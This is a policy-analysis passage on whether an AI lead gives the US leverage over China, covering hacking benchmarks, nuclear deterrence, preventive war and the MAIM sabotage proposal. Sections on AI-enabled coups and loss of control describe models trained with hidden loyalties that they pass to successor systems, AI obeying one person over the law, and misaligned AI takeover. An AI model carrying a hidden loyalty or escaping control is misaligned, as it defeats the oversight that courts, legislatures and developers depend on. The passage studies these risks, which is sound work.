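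How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast operators install the fixes and how fast the rival catches up. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If an operator takes six months to install a fix and the rival is four months behind, the system is exposed for two months. Many home computers update themselves within days, but a power station might run the same software for years. An intruder who got in during even a short lead could keep access after the operator had fixed the original flaw.

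China caught up quickly in finding security flaws but more slowly in exploiting them. In June, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). According to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its own comparison of the new model with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives later results from Anthropic and the security research firm Irregular.

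| Test of GLM-5.3 | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Making working attacks on software flaws | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos, 14% |
| Completing multi-stage attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 |

Nobody had verified Z.ai's figures when it published them, and Irregular's two sets of scenarios were not identical. Still, the first row suggests that the exclusive ability to find flaws at the level of Mythos lasted about four months, which matches the lag that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated for GLM-5.3. The advantage in carrying out a whole attack has lasted longer. By September GPT-6 Astra was also well ahead of the Chinese model, so the United States seems to have a rolling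 advantage in hacking, in which it keeps getting new abilities a few months early while losing exclusive control of the old ones.

It isn't obvious how a government could turn hacking ability into leverage. To threaten another government with a hacking attack, it has to make the threat believable, and the surest way is to show that it can get in. But the target can then look for the way in and close it. Hacking abilities therefore tend to be more useful for spying, or for a surprise attack at the start of a war, than for bargaining. Fearon thinks that if only one side can disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least for a short time. But if both sides have penetrated each other's systems, he expects both to have more reason not to start a complex operation, because neither commander can be sure it will work.

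Withholding a model could also give a country leverage, but rivals responded to Mythos by building substitutes. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to cut off access to its most capable models outside the US. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology has released a tool that it said could find bugs as well as Mythos. Its chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said such a weapon "can’t remain solely in American hands". He was selling a competing product and may have exaggerated its abilities, but his reaction shows why withholding a model works badly against a rival that can make its own.

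Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters publicly after delaying them by only two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once anyone can download a model, neither government can offer or withhold access to it.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to a decisive advantage. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Such a country can make invasion too dangerous to attempt, even if it can't match its enemy's army or economy.

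Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors and analysis could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage weapons. Robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which, he says, Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles.

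That example shows how demanding the task is. If 1% of 300 missiles get through, three reach their targets. Israel could live with three conventional warheads, but three nuclear ones might destroy three cities. The same problem faces a country that tries to destroy the weapons before their owner can launch them. If there are $n$ weapons to find and destroy, and the attacker destroys each with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

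$$P(\text{none survives}) = p^n.$$

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons would have about a 5% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a 99.98% chance against each weapon. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which real ones would not be. A single flaw in a command network might let the attacker disable many weapons at once, while one wrong assumption about how submarines hide might leave the whole fleet intact.

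Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together the first time, against an enemy that had secretly changed its defences. He doesn't see how even a very capable AI could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success, because it would have no data from real attempts.

The defending country can also make the problem harder. Fearon lists a number of countermeasures:

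- decoys that look like submarines or missile launchers, and random movements that an enemy can't predict
- command systems with no connection to outside networks, using codes on paper
- bombers in the air, hidden stocks of weapons, and missile submarines in large lakes out of reach of anti-submarine forces
- missiles that change course, torpedoes that cross oceans, and small bombs that agents smuggle into the enemy's country in advance

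States have already taken steps to preserve their ability to retaliate. Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a missile shield can't stop. Fearon also notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields, and a state could try the same with nuclear weapons. Some of these measures would make an accident or a mistaken launch more likely. Fearon accepts this, and claims only that they would preserve the ability to retaliate.

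His argument is strongest against an AI that is very capable but still has to act through hardware. He admits that it fails if AI can control people's minds, and that nobody can put tight limits on what superintelligence might do. Timing is a more serious problem, because a countermeasure that works in theory is no use if the leader attacks before the follower has built it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI capabilities gap can endanger nuclear deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, and that a country with weaker AI might not be able to build countermeasures quickly enough.

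Whether a tenfold fall in the leader's costs would make defence cheaper than attack depends on how expensive defence is to begin with. Suppose it now costs 20 times as much to stop a decoy as to build one. If the leader's costs fall to a tenth and the follower's stay the same, stopping a decoy still costs twice as much as building it. If the ratio today is five to one, the same fall makes defence cheaper. A follower six months behind would also soon get much of the same saving. The foundation's case is therefore worrying mainly if the leader stays well ahead for several years, which is longer than any current estimate of the gap.

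The Institute for Law & AI concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, and if deterrence doesn't survive, everyone is in serious danger, including the winner.

A lead could still be useful under nuclear deterrence. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet overwhelming American military superiority has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. When both sides care less about a dispute, the stronger one may get its way, because neither will risk nuclear war over it. For example, better targeting could help a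 country take a small piece of disputed territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Relying on such an advantage in a conflict over Taiwan would be dangerous, since both governments might care enough to keep accepting more risk of nuclear war.

### The American monopoly of 1945–49

From August 1945 to August 1949, the US was the only country with nuclear weapons, a more complete lead than anything Anthropic hopes for in AI. That makes the period the obvious historical test of whether a lead gives a country leverage over a rival, though the analogy has serious limits. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* examines how useful such analogies between nuclear weapons and superintelligence are.

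The US monopoly on the atomic bomb produced few clear concessions. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about it and conceded nothing in Romania or Bulgaria. Over the next three years Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Four months later the Soviet Union blockaded the western half of Berlin. The monopoly also did not stop Joseph Stalin from building his own bomb or persuade him to accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

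Some Soviet decisions might be evidence that the US atomic monopoly gave it power over Moscow. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946. President Harry Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Soviets also faced public pressure at the United Nations, and Iran had promised them an oil concession. During the Berlin blockade, the US sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and Stalin neither shot down the planes supplying the city nor attacked Western forces. He lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bombers may have made him more careful, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the success of the airlift gave him another reason to stop.

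The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American atomic monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, because it feared war. He also thinks the monopoly made Moscow less willing to compromise, because it feared looking weak. If Beijing reacted the same way to an American lead in AI, the lead might help keep the peace but make Chinese concessions harder to get.

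An advocate of AI leverage can reply that the US nuclear monopoly was a poor test of a decisive advantage. The US had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Washington also never backed a clear demand with a threat of nuclear war. These objections are fair, but the reasons for American restraint could easily apply to AI. A democratic government may be unwilling to start a war merely because it is ahead, and its rival may be able to count on that.

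The monopoly also ended earlier than the US expected. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, closely copying an American design that its spies had obtained. A government that plans to use a temporary lead has to know how long it will last, and the US was wrong by almost four years even though the Soviet project needed mines, reactors and factories. Stolen model parameters would be easier to copy and hide than a bomb project.

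### Arsenal size and the outcome of crises

Two statistical studies from 2013 reach opposite conclusions about whether nuclear strength gives a state leverage. In "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve", the political scientist Matthew Kroenig analysed 52 observations from crises between nuclear-armed states, each recording how one state did against one opponent. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their aims in a little over half of their confrontations, compared with about one in seven for states with fewer. Kroenig's explanation is that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one.

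In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about a fifth of the time, and other states about a third. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that having nuclear weapons made a threat no more likely to work.

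The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Kroenig compares larger nuclear arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't. Kroenig also counts a state as successful if it achieved its basic aims, even when it only wanted to keep what it had, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Both findings could be true if superiority helps a state resist demands but doesn't help it make them.

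Kroenig's evidence is also weaker than the count of 52 observations implies, because they come from only about 20 crises and include each confrontation twice, once from each side. The side with more warheads was often the United States, which also had a stronger economy and many allies, so it is hard to tell how much the warheads contributed. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may omit the most effective threats, because if a weak state gives way before anyone threatens it, there is no threat to count. They tried to adjust for this, but no adjustment can fully recover unrecorded cases.

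Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is more useful for AI than their success rates. They argue that a threat works better if the state making it can seize what it wants, or can carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy territory and using them would badly hurt the state that used them. AI might be better suited to both. Drones can help an army take ground, and a hacking attack or a ban on chip sales would hurt the leading state far less than a nuclear war. So the failure of nuclear threats doesn't prove that threats based on an AI lead would fail. But punishments that hurt the leading state less usually do less harm to the target as well, and the target may decide to put up with them.

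### Deterring, coercing and dominating

A lead deters if it stops a rival from doing something that it would otherwise have done. This is the most believable kind of leverage, because the rival only has to leave things as they are, and it is what the nuclear monopoly most plausibly achieved. It is also hard to prove, since a country that never meant to attack looks just like one that was deterred. Good evidence would be Chinese plans or private assessments showing that officials wanted to act but held back because of American AI. Anthropic would also have to show that its "powerful deterrent" adds something to the existing US nuclear deterrent. Defence against hacking is the most promising place to look, because if American networks became much harder to break into, there would be evidence in failed intrusions and abandoned campaigns.

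A country uses its lead to coerce a rival when it makes the rival give up something it wanted to keep. To show that this had happened, researchers would need a case in which Washington made a specific demand, tied it to a threat or offer that depended on its lead, and obtained a concession Beijing had previously refused. They would also have to rule out other explanations, such as tariffs. Slowing China down isn't enough. Export controls that Washington never intends to lift may widen the lead, but they give Beijing nothing to gain by conceding. Controls it would lift in exchange for something could give it leverage, although lifting them would shrink the lead.

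A decisive lead would let its holder impose its will even if the rival refused to give way. Against China, that would take a reliable way to destroy or block nearly all of its nuclear weapons, and enough factories to deploy it before China could respond. The US could test part of this on itself. Its navy could check whether AI repeatedly found American submarines whose captains were free to use decoys and change their habits. It could also test its missile defences against large mock attacks that their designers had not seen in advance. Even if these tests succeeded, the system might still fail against Chinese weapons that used methods no American had thought of. Revealing a strong result would also be dangerous, because a rival might believe it and attack before the system was ready.

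## How a gap between the countries could do harm

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in an AI race: loss of control, domination by a rival, and war. They regard only loss of control as new. The other two are familiar from earlier arms races, and both come from the gap between the countries. Domination requires one country to get far ahead and stay there, whereas war only requires a government to fear that this will happen.

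### What a Chinese winner might do

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could end this dependence on people and allow repression on a far greater scale. A ruler who no longer needed obedient police might also be very hard to remove, which is why Aschenbrenner worries that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent.

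There is good evidence that the Chinese government would use AI this way at home. In Xinjiang, where it has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, the police combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered a police app from the region for its 2019 report "China's Algorithms of Repression" and found that the system flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using a lot of electricity or seldom using the front door. Officers then had to investigate each person, so the system still needed a large police force. AI that could assess the records itself would need far fewer officers.

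Surveillance of this kind also seems to work. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. In separate work, they counted 201 deals in which Chinese companies sold facial recognition abroad and 128 in which American companies did. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China. This supports Anthropic's claim that China exports tools of repression, though American companies made nearly two-thirds as many deals overall.

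Anthropic also says that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China already intimidates its neighbours by holding large military exercises around Taiwan and firing water cannon at Philippine ships in the South China Sea, and an AI lead might make such pressure harder to resist. The evidence is weaker for larger claims, such as that Beijing would try to govern distant countries. Xinjiang is poor evidence for that claim because it shows how the party treats people it already rules.

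### Whether an American winner would be much better

The case for racing depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. That difference shrinks if an American victory would also put unchecked power in a few hands. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think it probably would. They argue that a system able to defeat rival armies could also defeat any institution at home, which would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or one part of the national security establishment. A shorter version of the paper, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), warns that Congress could not oversee such people and courts could not make them obey a ruling.

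"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI might help a few people seize power. A coup has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, as troops did in Moscow. AI could replace them. A president might deploy robots and software agents that obeyed him personally instead of the law. An executive might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopted, and the model might pass it on to successors it helped to build. A few people at the leading company might also keep its best system to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade while everyone else had nothing comparable. The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same abilities.

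Spreading access to AI conflicts with one way of racing China. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most mental work. A single secret project might widen the US lead, but it would also remove the competing companies and public scrutiny that make a takeover within the US harder.

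The US government's conduct gives some cause for concern. In early 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But Anthropic could refuse publicly and sue the government, which would have been much harder for a Chinese company.

Anyone who thinks AI could enable one country to conquer a nuclear power can't easily dismiss the danger of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. It may well be unlikely that any American faction will have AI that could overpower the army, Congress and every rival company, but the same doubt applies to China overpowering the United States.

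For people who value civil liberties, an American winner still looks clearly better, because the US has independent courts and competitive elections that might survive, and China has neither. How much better depends partly on how the US wins. Suppose someone rates a world under an accountable winner at 100 and one under an unaccountable winner at 0, and is sure that a Chinese winner would be unaccountable. If an American winner has a 90% chance of staying accountable, an American win is worth 90 points more than a Chinese one. If a secret crash programme cuts that chance to 50%, the difference falls to 50 points, so the programme removes almost half the benefit of winning. People in India or Brazil might see a smaller difference from the start, since they have no vote in either country.

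### Why a falling state might attack first

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon explained why they sometimes can't. One of his reasons is that a rising state can't credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. Now suppose one of them expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% next year. A war would then be worth 10 to this falling state and 70 to its rival, so the rival would never leave it more than 30. The falling state attacks now because it can expect 40 from fighting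 today and at most 30 if it waits.

Both would be better off with a permanent even split, which gives each of them 50 instead of 40. The rising state might offer this sincerely. But next year it will be able to demand more, and nobody can make it keep its word. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the falling state's chances of winning a war now and later, and let $c_F$ and $c_R$ be the costs of war to the falling and the rising state, as shares of what is at stake. Fighting now gives the falling state $p_1 - c_F$, and the best deal it could get later is $p_2 + c_R$. Leaving aside what it enjoys in the meantime, it does better by attacking if

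$$p_1 - p_2 > c_F + c_R.$$

The falling state has a reason to fight only if its expected loss of power is larger than the combined cost of war. In the example, the loss is 0.3 and the cost is 0.2. If the falling state's chance of winning had dropped only to 40%, it could have hoped for as much as 50 next year and would have had no reason to fight.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, once the US is clearly winning, it promises not to interfere in China's affairs. The plan has a serious problem, because by then Beijing could do little if Washington broke the promise, and a later president might break it.

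The inequality also shows why nuclear weapons make preventive attacks unlikely. Its left side can't exceed 1, so if the two sides would together lose more in a war than what they are fighting over is worth, no shift in power is large enough to cause one. The US and China would lose more in a nuclear war than almost anything they dispute is worth. A government might still attack if it thought that its survival was at stake or that it could keep the war small.

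### Data centres, Taiwan and nuclear forces

Data centres are the most direct target for a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project. They are large, they can't move, and their demand for electricity helps outsiders find them. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Katzke and Futerman think China might try a limited attack on American AI facilities, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not reply with its full arsenal. They argue that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

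At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, such an attack would have to destroy eight-ninths of American compute to bring the US down to China's level. China could delay a single project with far less destruction, especially if the US had gathered that project at one heavily guarded site. Katzke and Futerman point out that gathering a project this way makes it harder to steal from but easier to bomb. But China could not be sure how the US, a nuclear power, would respond to a strike on its territory, and if the attack only partly succeeded, China might still be behind and also be at war.

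Taiwan is a more likely place for a war to start. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing already claims the island, so AI would add to an existing quarrel. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Export controls may add to the danger, because the less China can buy of what Taiwan makes, the less it loses if a blockade or invasion stops production. China would still face sanctions and perhaps war with the United States. Stopping Taiwan's factories also wouldn't disable the chips already in American data centres, so an attack could slow the growth of an American lead over several years but would come too late to stop a project months from completion.

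Nuclear forces could make a crisis more dangerous even if AI never becomes able to destroy them. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists think stability depends on each side staying vulnerable to the other, and superintelligence threatens to end that vulnerability for the country that has it. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state might go further and let AI make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, which it built to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. They add that an adversary could manipulate such an AI. Unlike a preventive attack, such a launch would come from a belief that the enemy was about to strike, so a false alarm could cause it.

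### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to superintelligence depends on two beliefs: that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. If both are true, China's leaders would see an American project as a threat to their survival and have a reason to attack it. The beliefs that justify the race therefore also make it self-defeating.

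They consider how the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and find no safe way. If China didn't realise what superintelligence means, they argue, the US would have no rival to race against. The US couldn't hide its progress, because a project of that size would be visible in its energy use, its suppliers and the movements of its researchers. China might hold back if it expected to win, but only in a race so close that the US had no time to spare for safety. Spying adds to the danger whether or not it succeeds, because if China can steal the research, the US loses its lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

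A country that avoided war would face two more barriers. AI that could suddenly overpower every army would have to improve so fast that its developers might lose control of it. If the developers kept control, they would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

The argument applies only to people who hold both beliefs. Anthropic expects the contest to continue indefinitely, so it can deny that anyone will gain a decisive advantage, but it then has a weaker reason to accept the dangers of moving fast. The step about China being unaware of the stakes is the least convincing. Washington might race because it expects Beijing to grasp the stakes in two years and wants a head start. That plan would be coherent but risky, since Beijing might grasp them sooner, partway through the project.

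Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability $q$. It expects $10q$ from holding back and $2q + (1 - q)$ from racing. With these payoffs, it should hold back if $q$ is greater than one in nine, which requires only slight trust.

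The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on valuing winning alone at only 2. A government that valued it at 12 would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman set the value so low because they think the winner would probably face a war, a loss of control or a seizure of power at home. An official who thinks those dangers are small will value winning more highly, and may therefore see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

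### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the fear of attack could be stabilising. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), they propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The rivals might secretly spoil a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the major AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

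Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, sets out the argument that the threat of sabotage deters both countries, before criticising it. According to this argument, if superintelligence would give the US a decisive strategic advantage, China would rather risk war than wait. If both governments know this, neither should start a bid for dominance, because the other would sabotage it.

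MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction. But while nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, MAIM threatens an attack in response to research, which advances gradually and looks much like ordinary business. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could judge the other side's progress reliably enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

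A defender of MAIM can answer that sabotage doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets if it can ruin one important training run. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. An AI developer could also recover, by restarting a run from a saved copy and guarding it better. Repeated sabotage might delay the developer by months, which could matter a lot when the gap is only a few months long, but each attack would also give the victim a reason to retaliate.

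China also might not know when to act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the think tank IAPS describes China as a capable spying power that will watch American projects closely, and doubts that American companies can keep its spies out. But IAPS also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they might recognise the danger too late to sabotage the American projects. Good spying would also weaken MAIM, because a country that could see inside its rival's project could probably copy it and would then have less need to attack.

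In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer an alternative that doesn't depend on stopping anyone. They want the US to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however fast the technology advances. In Fearon's terms, such defences reduce the power a country expects to lose if its rival gets ahead, and so reduce its reason to attack first. US defences would reassure China only if China could build similar ones.

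### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the most detailed assessment in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They examine three scenarios for how such pressures might lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

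The second finding reverses the usual picture, in which a desperate follower attacks the leader. It fits Fearon's theory, because a leader whose monopoly is about to end also expects to lose power. The leader may also have better reasons to act than a follower, because it may have stronger forces and it already knows what the technology can do, whereas a follower has to guess.

There is a close parallel in the 1960s, when the US considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The US chose not to attack even though China was much weaker then and had none of the hundreds of nuclear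 weapons it has today.

According to passages quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk of an attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI could change the world may also give those leaders a reason to attack.

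Rendall and colleagues have further reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Hacking might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think that if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

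These doubts are persuasive for now, but most of them depend on officials dismissing very powerful AI as science fiction. That will be harder to do if AI keeps improving and begins to produce new weapons. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence because players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, but it shows that people who accept the premises sometimes choose war.

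### Which gap is the most dangerous

| Gap | Danger of domination | Danger of war |
|---|---|---|
| Small and steady | Low, because the follower soon matches each advance | Fairly low, because neither side expects to lose much power |
| Growing fast | Rising | High, if the follower thinks the lead will be decisive |
| Large and steady | Highest | Lower, unless the leader attacks to keep its monopoly |
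| Uncertain | Depends on the true gap | High in a crisis, when both sides may expect to win |

The danger of domination grows with the size of the lead and how long it lasts. Likewise, inside a country, a company far ahead of its competitors has a better chance of seizing power than one whose competitors are equally advanced.

The risk of war depends more on how the gap is expected to change than on its size. A country is most tempted to attack while it still has a good chance of winning but expects to lose that chance soon. Once it has fallen far behind, it gains less by attacking now instead of later, because most of the loss has already happened. A very large American lead might therefore be fairly peaceful once it existed, at least if Washington didn't use it to coerce Beijing, but the period in which the lead grew would be dangerous.

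Uncertainty about the gap could also lead to war. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states have private information about their own strength and reasons to exaggerate or hide it. AI makes this problem worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and secret hacking could leave one side weaker than it realizes. In the earlier example, the dispute is worth 100, with war costing each side 10. If each government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60.

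Uncertainty can also make a government more careful. If Beijing doesn't know whether superintelligence is possible, or whether an attack would stop it, waiting looks better than starting a war that might achieve nothing. The danger is probably greatest when a government feels sure that a decisive lead is coming but doesn't know when, because it may then attack on a rumour.

Anthropic says that the 12- to 24-month lead it wants would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". A wider lead could relieve the pressure on American companies to hurry. But Katzke and Futerman's analysis suggests that a close race also gives the follower a reason not to attack, because it might still win the race. Whether widening the lead makes war more likely depends largely on what Chinese leaders think the lead is for. If they expect it to give the United States somewhat better software and faster economic growth,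 a year's lead wouldn't be worth a war. But Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman quote, meaning that AI would allow democracies to keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese planners who believe him have more reason to fear a lead of the same length.

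## How capability could do harm whoever holds it

A government can dominate a rival only with AI it controls. If a system doesn't do what its developers intend, and they can't stop it, it endangers the country that built it as much as any other. According to the AI Frontiers article, the belief that superintelligence could defeat any army makes winning a race look valuable, but also implies that losing control would be catastrophic.

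A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose an American rates a world in which the US controls superintelligence at 100, one in which China controls it at 20, and one in which nobody controls it at 0. If either country would lose control with probability $\ell$, an American superintelligence is worth

$$(1 - \ell) \times (100 - 20)$$

points more than a Chinese one. The difference is 72 points if $\ell$ is 10%, 40 points if it is 50%, and less than one point if it is 99%. Ownership therefore protects nobody after a loss of control, but it still matters a great deal beforehand unless loss of control is almost certain. The owner's caution matters too. If the US had an 85% chance of losing control and China only 10%, this American should prefer China to win, by 18 points to 15.

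### A safe limit for each developer

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) develops the argument with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the range of capability levels it can build or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

This is close to the idea of excess capability, except that Carlsmith gives each developer its own frontier and its own safe level. In a race, the most dangerous system may therefore not be the most capable one. For example, a follower at 90 with a safety range of 80 is less safe than a leader at 100 with a range of 105, because only the follower has exceeded its range. A follower can thus create a new danger just by catching up. A thief who steals a model gets all its capability, but not the staff and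 monitoring that kept the model within the original developer's range.

The model's other two abilities are risk evaluation, which a developer uses to judge how close its frontier is to the limit of its safety range, and capability restraint, which lets it stop before crossing that limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much of today's safety research is risk evaluation, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop. They add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. AI that helps with safety research could make up some of the lost time, but a developer in a race has a strong reason to use it for capability research instead.

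They also argue that alignment wouldn't be enough. They list five possible catastrophes, each of which would kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- misaligned AI takes over
- someone misuses AI that obeys them
- a country starts a preventive war
- repeated disruptions weaken institutions until they collapse
- people gradually hand over power to AI systems that follow instructions

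Technical alignment directly addresses only the first of these dangers. It could even make misuse worse, because an obedient system is more useful to a malicious owner. Reducing the others requires laws, agreements and stronger institutions, which take time to build however good the models are. Five independent risks of 2% each would give a combined risk of almost 10%. The actual risks aren't fully independent, but an estimate for AI takeover alone may still understate the total.

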